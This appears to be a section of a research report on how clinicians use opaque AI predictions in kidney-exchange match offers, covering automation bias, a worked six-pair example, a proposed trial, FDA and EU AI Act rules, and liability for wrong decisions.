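#### Showing uncertainty

Showing clinicians the model's confidence level has had mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found two studies that tested this. In one, it improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI's stated certainty was high, perhaps because they stopped checking. In the other, experts and non-experts responded differently when the AI's certainty was low. Accuracy therefore matters most for high confidence levels.

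#### Withholding advice

A model could instead withhold any prediction whose chance of being wrong is above the break-even error rate, which was 31% for the dermatologists in Küper's study.

A rule that withholds advice when the model is uncertain works only if the model can estimate its own chance of error. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial with 2,164 outpatients in which a chatbot called in a nurse when the system detected uncertainty. The system flagged 34 of the 40 responses that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. In kidney exchange, clinicians might also assume that advice without a warning is sound. The model would withhold advice most often for patients with rare combinations of antibodies, who may need help the most.

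#### Less directive advice

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested whether offering several options instead of one recommendation encourages independent thought. In the study, 228 critical care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six complex cases. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

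| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the formats differed significantly from no advice, but the single recommendation did significantly better than the list of options to avoid. Physicians who received a poor recommendation often chose a similar but better treatment, and a few said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Some who received several options were frustrated that the options conflicted.

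Part of this benefit may not carry over to a yes-or-no decision about a kidney. The nearest equivalents to adjusting a treatment would be asking for another test or for the donor's other kidney.

#### Supporting evidence

Clinicians could also receive evidence to check the advice against. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and its help raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. When they judged that the model's citation supported its answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% instead of 92%).

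Another approach is to show clinicians past cases with a confirmed diagnosis. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, physicians saw four confirmed examples of the disease that the AI had diagnosed. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 69%, compared with 64% when they saw only its diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 27% with or without the examples. Showing a nephrologist similar past donors might therefore help them accept a sound prediction, but there is little reason to expect it to help them recognize a bad one.

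#### Training

General education about AI has not helped much. The review that examined displays of uncertainty also found that teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and that greater knowledge of AI either had no effect on their decisions or made them worse. Practice on one system's errors might work better, although immediate feedback did little to protect the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study.

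#### Requiring a reason

An exchange could require a reason when a clinician rejects a prediction, as OPTN's form already does when a hospital refuses a match offer. This would help developers find faults in the model, but it would make rejecting advice more work than following it.

Agudo and colleagues describe an extreme case from Catalonia, where officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend, and a second person must approve any change to its rating. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The approval rule may not be why they disagree so rarely, since they may not know how often the system is wrong.

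Reasons are also easy to copy. Yan's trainees had to choose a reason for every answer, and many of those who saw wrong advice before answering chose the AI's reason as well as its plan. A fairer rule would require clinicians to give a short reason for every decision before they see the prediction.

### Committees and audits

Committees work best when their members make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about eye screening: an additional reader can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers do not share them. A committee of nephrologists who all undervalue older donors will approve a model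 that also undervalues them.

Before the American deadline for preliminary answers to a match offer, a committee of two or three clinicians from other hospitals could review a refusal that conflicts with a favourable prediction and ask the hospital to reconsider. Each review would take several people's time, so the committee would probably have to limit itself to refusals that would stop several transplants.

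An audit can take longer and use more evidence. If a living donor refused by one hospital later gives a kidney to a patient at another, the audit could track how well that kidney works. This is an imperfect test of the refusal, because a kidney that works well in one patient might have been wrong for another. The audit should also include some accepted offers, because if hospitals have to defend only their refusals, clinicians may start accepting kidneys they have good reason to doubt.

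### One match offer in two designs

The six-pair pool used earlier shows why the timing of a decision matters. A programme that maximises transplants selects the 2–3–4 cycle and the 5–6 swap, which gives five transplants. In the cycle, donor 3 gives to patient 4. Suppose donor 3 is 66 and has healthy kidneys, one of which would last patient 4 about fifteen years. Patient 4's nephrologist is undecided because of the donor's age and will follow the model's prediction.

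Suppose first that the prediction is wrong. The model uses an old blood test and predicts that the kidney will last only six years.

If the nephrologist sees this prediction with the match offer, she refuses, and the cycle collapses. Patients 2, 3 and 4 miss a transplant, and only the 5–6 swap goes ahead. Pair 2 could have swapped with pair 1, but will have to wait for another match run, which could be three months away in a programme with quarterly runs.

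If she sees the same prediction during pre-screening, she rules out donor 3 before the match run. The software then selects two swaps, 1–2 and either 4–5 or 5–6, for four transplants. Patient 2 still gets a kidney, and so does patient 1, who would otherwise have missed out. Patient 3 does not get one. Donor 3 can give only to patient 4, so pair 3 has no other possible exchange.

If the model has the latest blood test and correctly predicts fifteen years, the nephrologist accepts donor 3 in both designs. All five transplants can then go ahead if the other hospitals also accept.

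| Prediction for donor 3's kidney | Transplants, advice with the offer | Transplants, advice at pre-screening |
|---|---|---|
| Six years (wrong) | 2 | 4 |
| Fifteen years (right) | 5 | 5 |

A refusal based on a correct forecast of six years would harm the other pairs just as much, and deciding earlier would reduce that harm too.

The timing of the nephrologist's decision may matter more than whether she judges before seeing the advice. If she wrongly refuses with probability $r$, the expected number of transplants is $5-3r$ when she decides on the match offer and $5-r$ when she decides at pre-screening. Yan's trainees were wrong 63% of the time when they saw wrong advice first and 47% of the time when they judged first. If the nephrologist made mistakes at the same rates and decided on the match offer, judging first would raise the expected number of transplants from 3.1 to 3.6. Moving the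 decision to pre-screening would raise it to 4.4 if she still saw the advice first, and to 4.5 if she judged first.

Pre-screening has disadvantages that this example leaves out. A mistaken "no" could also block donor 3 in later runs unless the hospital reviews it. Clinicians may give less thought to a donor who might never be offered to their patient. In the American pilot, they later refused many donors they had accepted in advance. A programme could therefore ask clinicians to judge selected donors before the match run, then show them the prediction before the run begins. When an offer arrived, the software could highlight anything that had changed since then, such as a new blood test.

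### A trial of opaque advice in kidney exchange

An experiment on opaque advice in kidney exchange would need clinicians who decide on match offers, and predictions whose errors the researchers know. It could use a simulator like SimUNet, which UNOS says records whether people accept an offer, how confident they are, why they decline and how long they take.

About 100 transplant surgeons and nephrologists from hospitals of different sizes would take part. Coordinators could too, but the researchers should analyse their answers separately.

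Each participant would review 24 simulated living-donor offers over several weeks, with two business days to answer each one. Eight offers would come without advice and 16 with a prediction. Four predictions would be wrong, two of them too favourable and two not favourable enough. The model would therefore be right 75% of the time, as in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in trauma care. Each offer would appear with a correct prediction for some participants, a wrong one for others and none for the rest, whose answers would show how clinicians decide without advice.

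**Known errors.** Some wrong predictions would be about the kidney and would stem from a mistake that a careful reader could find in the donor's record, such as an out-of-date test result. Others would be about the patient's wait. The researchers could calculate the true expected wait by simulating the same exchange thousands of times. As in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, a panel of experts would decide in advance whether it was better to accept or refuse each kidney, and the researchers would leave out offers on which the panel could not agree.

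The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. Two groups would see the prediction alongside the donor's record, and the other two would see it only after recording their own judgement. In each pair, one group could open the model's inputs and formula, while the other would see only the result. Both would get the same predictions, so any difference between them would come from being able to inspect the model. For a random half of the offers, the screen would also show how many other transplants depended on the answer.

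The main outcome would be how often participants decided correctly, counted separately for correct and incorrect advice. The researchers would then build simulated cycles by drawing one answer for each hospital from participants in the same group. They would count completed transplants, unsuitable kidneys accepted, and patients who lost a suitable kidney because another hospital wrongly refused. They could also estimate the effect of pre-screening by entering the same answers before a simulated match run, although clinicians might answer differently at that stage.

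The proposed size should be enough to detect a large effect of order. Suppose judging first improved decisions made with wrong advice by 16 percentage points, as it did for Yan's trainees. With four wrong predictions per participant and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the researchers would need about 47 people for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect half that size would require nearly 400 people in total. That is more than the 191 transplant clinicians in the tacrolimus experiment, so researchers would probably have to recruit in several countries.

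## Legal duties and responsibility for the decision

In every design described so far, a clinician can refuse a kidney whatever the software recommends. American and European law both rely on that clinician, but they deal differently with advice the clinician cannot inspect. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. In the European Union, developers of "high-risk" AI must make it transparent, among other duties.

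### The American test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress exempted certain decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains that software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
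2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Developers can still sell software that fails a criterion, for example because clinicians cannot check its advice, but the software counts as a medical device and may need FDA clearance or approval first.

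Advice can be opaque because its grounds are hidden, are too complex to follow or take too long to read, and the fourth criterion treats these cases differently. Software that hides its grounds fails the criterion. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer discloses that the training data covered 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but not exactly what the software takes from the patient's record or which variables most influenced the result. The clinician has plenty of time but cannot review the basis for the suggestions, so the software is a device.

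Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Complexity alone does not disqualify software, so developers can use machine learning if they describe the inputs, general method, data and validation results in plain language, and if the software points out missing or unexpected patient data.

The test is based on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, and the FDA suggests usability testing only in some cases. Software could therefore pass without evidence that clinicians catch its errors. The Australian students in the prescribing experiment could check every alert in a drug reference, yet they usually left out a safe drug when an alert wrongly warned against it.

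### What changed in 2026

The previous (2022) edition of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* exempted fewer predictions. A risk score for a specific disease or condition failed the third criterion, and software for urgent decisions failed both the third and the fourth. The FDA based these rules partly on automation bias, arguing that people are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than an item from a list, and that urgency leaves them too little time to consider other information.

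Experiments only partly support this reasoning. In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study, physicians who saw a single recommendation did no worse than those who saw several options. People in a hurry gave advice more weight in some experiments but not in others.

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected a leftover passage on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA replaced the guidance without seeking public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

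The most important change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that fails the third criterion because it gives a single answer, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Because this is an enforcement policy rather than a change in the law, the FDA could reverse it.

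Urgency now counts only under the fourth criterion, which makes little difference because software must meet all four. The FDA also asks for less detail about the model. In 2022 it recommended summarizing the "logic or methods", but it now recommends summarizing the "general approach", which might not include the logic.

The guidance has no example of a prediction about a kidney offer, but its reasoning suggests the following answers.

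| Invented prediction of how long a kidney will last | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Living donor, based on test results, with the basis disclosed | Probably regulated | Probably not enforced |
| Same, but with the inputs kept secret | Regulated | Regulated |
| Same as the first, but the software also analyses a kidney scan | Regulated | Regulated |
| Deceased donor, with an answer due within an hour | Regulated | Probably regulated |

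The last row depends on whether an allocation deadline makes a decision time-critical. The FDA's examples are mostly emergencies such as stroke and sepsis, but its concern about too little time for review also applies to a doctor with an hour to answer an offer. The same model could therefore need clearance for deceased-donor offers but not for match offers.

### European duties

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets rules on transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, an online text of the amended law, developers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect its accuracy. When appropriate, they must also report how well it performs for particular groups of patients. They have to provide information that helps explain an output only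 "where applicable". The Act's requirement to report performance is therefore stronger than its requirement to explain outputs, which suits forecasts that a clinician cannot check against a donor's file.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

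Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt this will have much effect. The developer must enable awareness of automation bias, although some of its causes lie in how the hospital organises the work. The hospital must separately assign oversight to competent people. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a court would need to know what an unbiased clinician would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards accompanying the Act to refer to current research on how people use AI.

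Experiments give more reason for doubt. Flawed suggestions misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output. The clause on awareness also covers only the error of accepting wrong advice, not that of rejecting correct advice. A developer could comply by issuing a warning that made clinicians distrust all advice. Such a warning would have made the dermatologists who kept their own wrong answers even less likely to change them.

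None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The original timetable would have brought every part of the Act into effect by August 2027, but preparation of the technical standards fell behind. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law passed in July, set later dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public services | 2 December 2027 |
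| Regulated products, such as certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The amendment also weakened organisations' duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

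Medical device companies had hoped to avoid the high-risk rules. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, reports that the July amendment kept them under those rules. In December 2025 the European Commission had separately proposed making medical device law the main set of rules for AI devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*.

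### Whether the rules cover a match run

The FDA's criteria fit a match run poorly because they describe advice about treating one patient, while a match run chooses transplants for a whole pool. If each match offer counts as a treatment recommendation, a clinician can review why the donor appears compatible but not why the software selected that cycle. Software would fail the first criterion if it worked out a donor's tissue type from gene-sequencing data, but probably not if it used the type reported by a laboratory.

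An ordinary match run may not count as AI under the European Act either, because it follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. However, the July amendment lists "search and optimisation" among AI technologies, so optimisation software is not automatically excluded. The Dutch, Spanish and Italian programmes are in the EU, unlike the British exchange.

A learned model that set priorities between patients would be more likely to qualify as high-risk. The Act's listed uses include AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential services, including healthcare. The European Commission's guidelines give software that decides who gets a limited supply of home care as an example of a high-risk system. Kidneys are also scarce, so software that ranked patients for a public exchange would probably be high-risk too. But the guidelines were still a draft when McCann FitzGerald's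 *Essential Services Spotlight* summarised them.

An AI system that makes predictions about an individual donor's kidney would come under the EU's rules for high-risk AI in products. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these rules apply where EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Unlike in the United States, a developer could not avoid such rules by letting clinicians inspect the model.

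European data protection law may apply to the match run itself. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, cite official guidance that applies this right to decisions about access to health services and requires any human review to be meaningful. In an exchange without a review committee, clinicians review the offers, but nobody reviews the outcome for patients the software leaves out. The law has exceptions, including explicit consent, so an exchange might avoid the problem by asking patients to agree in advance.

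*AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide* (Lazarus, 2026) argues that organ allocation must stay accountable to people. In the British match run, the people who set the rules are accountable, since no clinician chooses between the patients. If a learned model set the priorities, the exchange would need somebody who could explain and defend them.

### Who is liable for a wrong decision

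A patient harmed after a doctor followed wrong advice could sue the hospital, either as the doctor's employer or for running an unsafe system, or could sue the developer. Holm and colleagues, who discuss mainly English law, think all of these claims would be difficult.

In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what the doctor did, provided that their view has a logical basis. The Dutch nephrologists who judged six borderline kidneys agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. For such a kidney, a doctor could probably find responsible colleagues to defend either decision. This would protect the doctor whether they followed a wrong prediction or rejected a correct one.

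That protection could weaken if using the model became normal practice. A doctor who rejected a correct prediction would then need a reason that a court found logical, and the software's records might show that she had seen the prediction.

Holm and colleagues describe a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who must use an AI that she believes is more accurate than the average specialist. The AI gives a 76% chance that her patient has condition A. She starts the treatment for A, but the patient turns out to have a less likely condition for which that treatment is dangerous. By the usual standard, she is negligent if a specialist would have made the right decision. But her hospital told her to trust the system and gave her little time to question it.

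If courts excuse doctors who follow AI advice they cannot inspect, improvements in the software would make it harder for injured patients to prove negligence and get compensation. Fewer patients would be harmed, but it would be less reasonable to expect a doctor to overrule the software.

Suing the developer can also be difficult. Under product liability law, patients do not have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective. Some countries do not treat software as a product, and British law gives developers a defence if nobody could have been expected to discover the defect at the time. A single error does not prove a defect. Two models might each diagnose 97% of patients correctly but fail on different ones, so a patient could not show that one model was defective just because the other would have diagnosed them correctly.

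In kidney exchange, a doctor's decision can affect patients she has never treated. In the earlier example, a nephrologist refused donor 3 because of a wrong prediction, and her own patient and patients 2 and 3 all lost their transplants. Doctors generally owe a duty of care to their own patients, so patients 2 and 3 would probably struggle to bring a claim against her.

### The case for no-fault compensation

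Holm and colleagues would avoid most of these disputes by compensating patients from a fund without asking who was at fault. Patients would need to show only that their care had an unexpected and harmful outcome. Nobody would have to establish why the model failed or whether another doctor would have followed its advice. The fund could then try to recover the money from developers whose systems were faulty, which would give them a reason to correct errors.

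New Zealand has had a no-fault compensation scheme for injuries since 1974. From 1992 until 2005, patients had to show a medical error to qualify. Dropping this requirement made compensation easier to get and increased its cost. Critics of such schemes worry that doctors and hospitals will be less careful if nobody is blamed.

It would also be hard to say which kidney failures were unexpected. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a kidney will last between eight and fourteen years, and it lasts six. If the model is well calibrated, one kidney in five will fall outside the predicted range, so the early failure does not show that the advice was wrong. Paying for every such failure would make a fund expensive, but paying only for the model's mistakes would still require the fund to investigate the model.

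No-fault compensation might not help patients 2 and 3 either. They lost a planned transplant, but they had no right to a particular kidney before the match run, and their illness was the same afterwards. The fund would have to decide whether losing a match counts as an injury.

### Responsibility for advice that cannot be inspected

There is a good argument that a clinician is morally responsible for acting on advice she cannot inspect, a question that compensation does not settle. Doctors take responsibility for decisions based on laboratory results they could not reproduce, and the arguments of London and of Durán and Jongsma support relying on a well-tested model in the same way. A nephrologist with a match offer can ask how accurate the model has been and whether its record includes patients like hers. She can also compare its prediction with the donor's test results or refuse the kidney.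 She chooses whether to rely on the model, and her patient needs someone who can explain the decision.

The argument against blaming the clinician is that people deserve blame only if they could have known better. If a nephrologist cannot tell wrong predictions from right ones, she can avoid the wrong ones only by ignoring them all, which would also harm patients. Nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study failed to catch half of the wrong recommendations, despite repeated feedback on their mistakes. When many conscientious people make the same error, the system is probably part of the cause. Blaming the clinician can also protect the developer and the hospital, which could have tested the model on thousands of cases before asking her to use it.

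This second argument shows that clinicians are not responsible for every error in the advice they follow, but they are still responsible for checking what they can. Suppose a model underestimates how long a kidney will last because it used an old blood test when the donor's record contains a newer one. A nephrologist with several days to decide should notice that, though the developer is also at fault if the model should have used the newer result. If a waiting-time forecast is wrong because the developer trained it on patients who found matches unusually quickly, she has no way of knowing. The developer and the exchange that adopted the forecast are responsible for that error.

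A hospital takes on more of the responsibility for a decision when it shows a doctor an unfamiliar prediction during a one-hour deceased-donor offer, because it knows she does not have time to examine the model before answering.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes Ben Green's proposal to shift oversight from individuals to institutions. An institution would have to justify and evaluate an AI system, and the public would have a democratic say in whether to approve it. For a kidney exchange, this could mean publishing the model's track record and naming a body that can withdraw the model.

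If institutions took all the responsibility, however, a clinician might use the computer's answer to avoid guilt and stop looking for the old blood test. Avoiding guilt in this way appealed to one of Keswani and colleagues' participants. The nephrologist should therefore remain answerable for her review of the donor. The exchange should remain answerable for the quality of its forecasts and for how its rules treat patients at other hospitals when she refuses.
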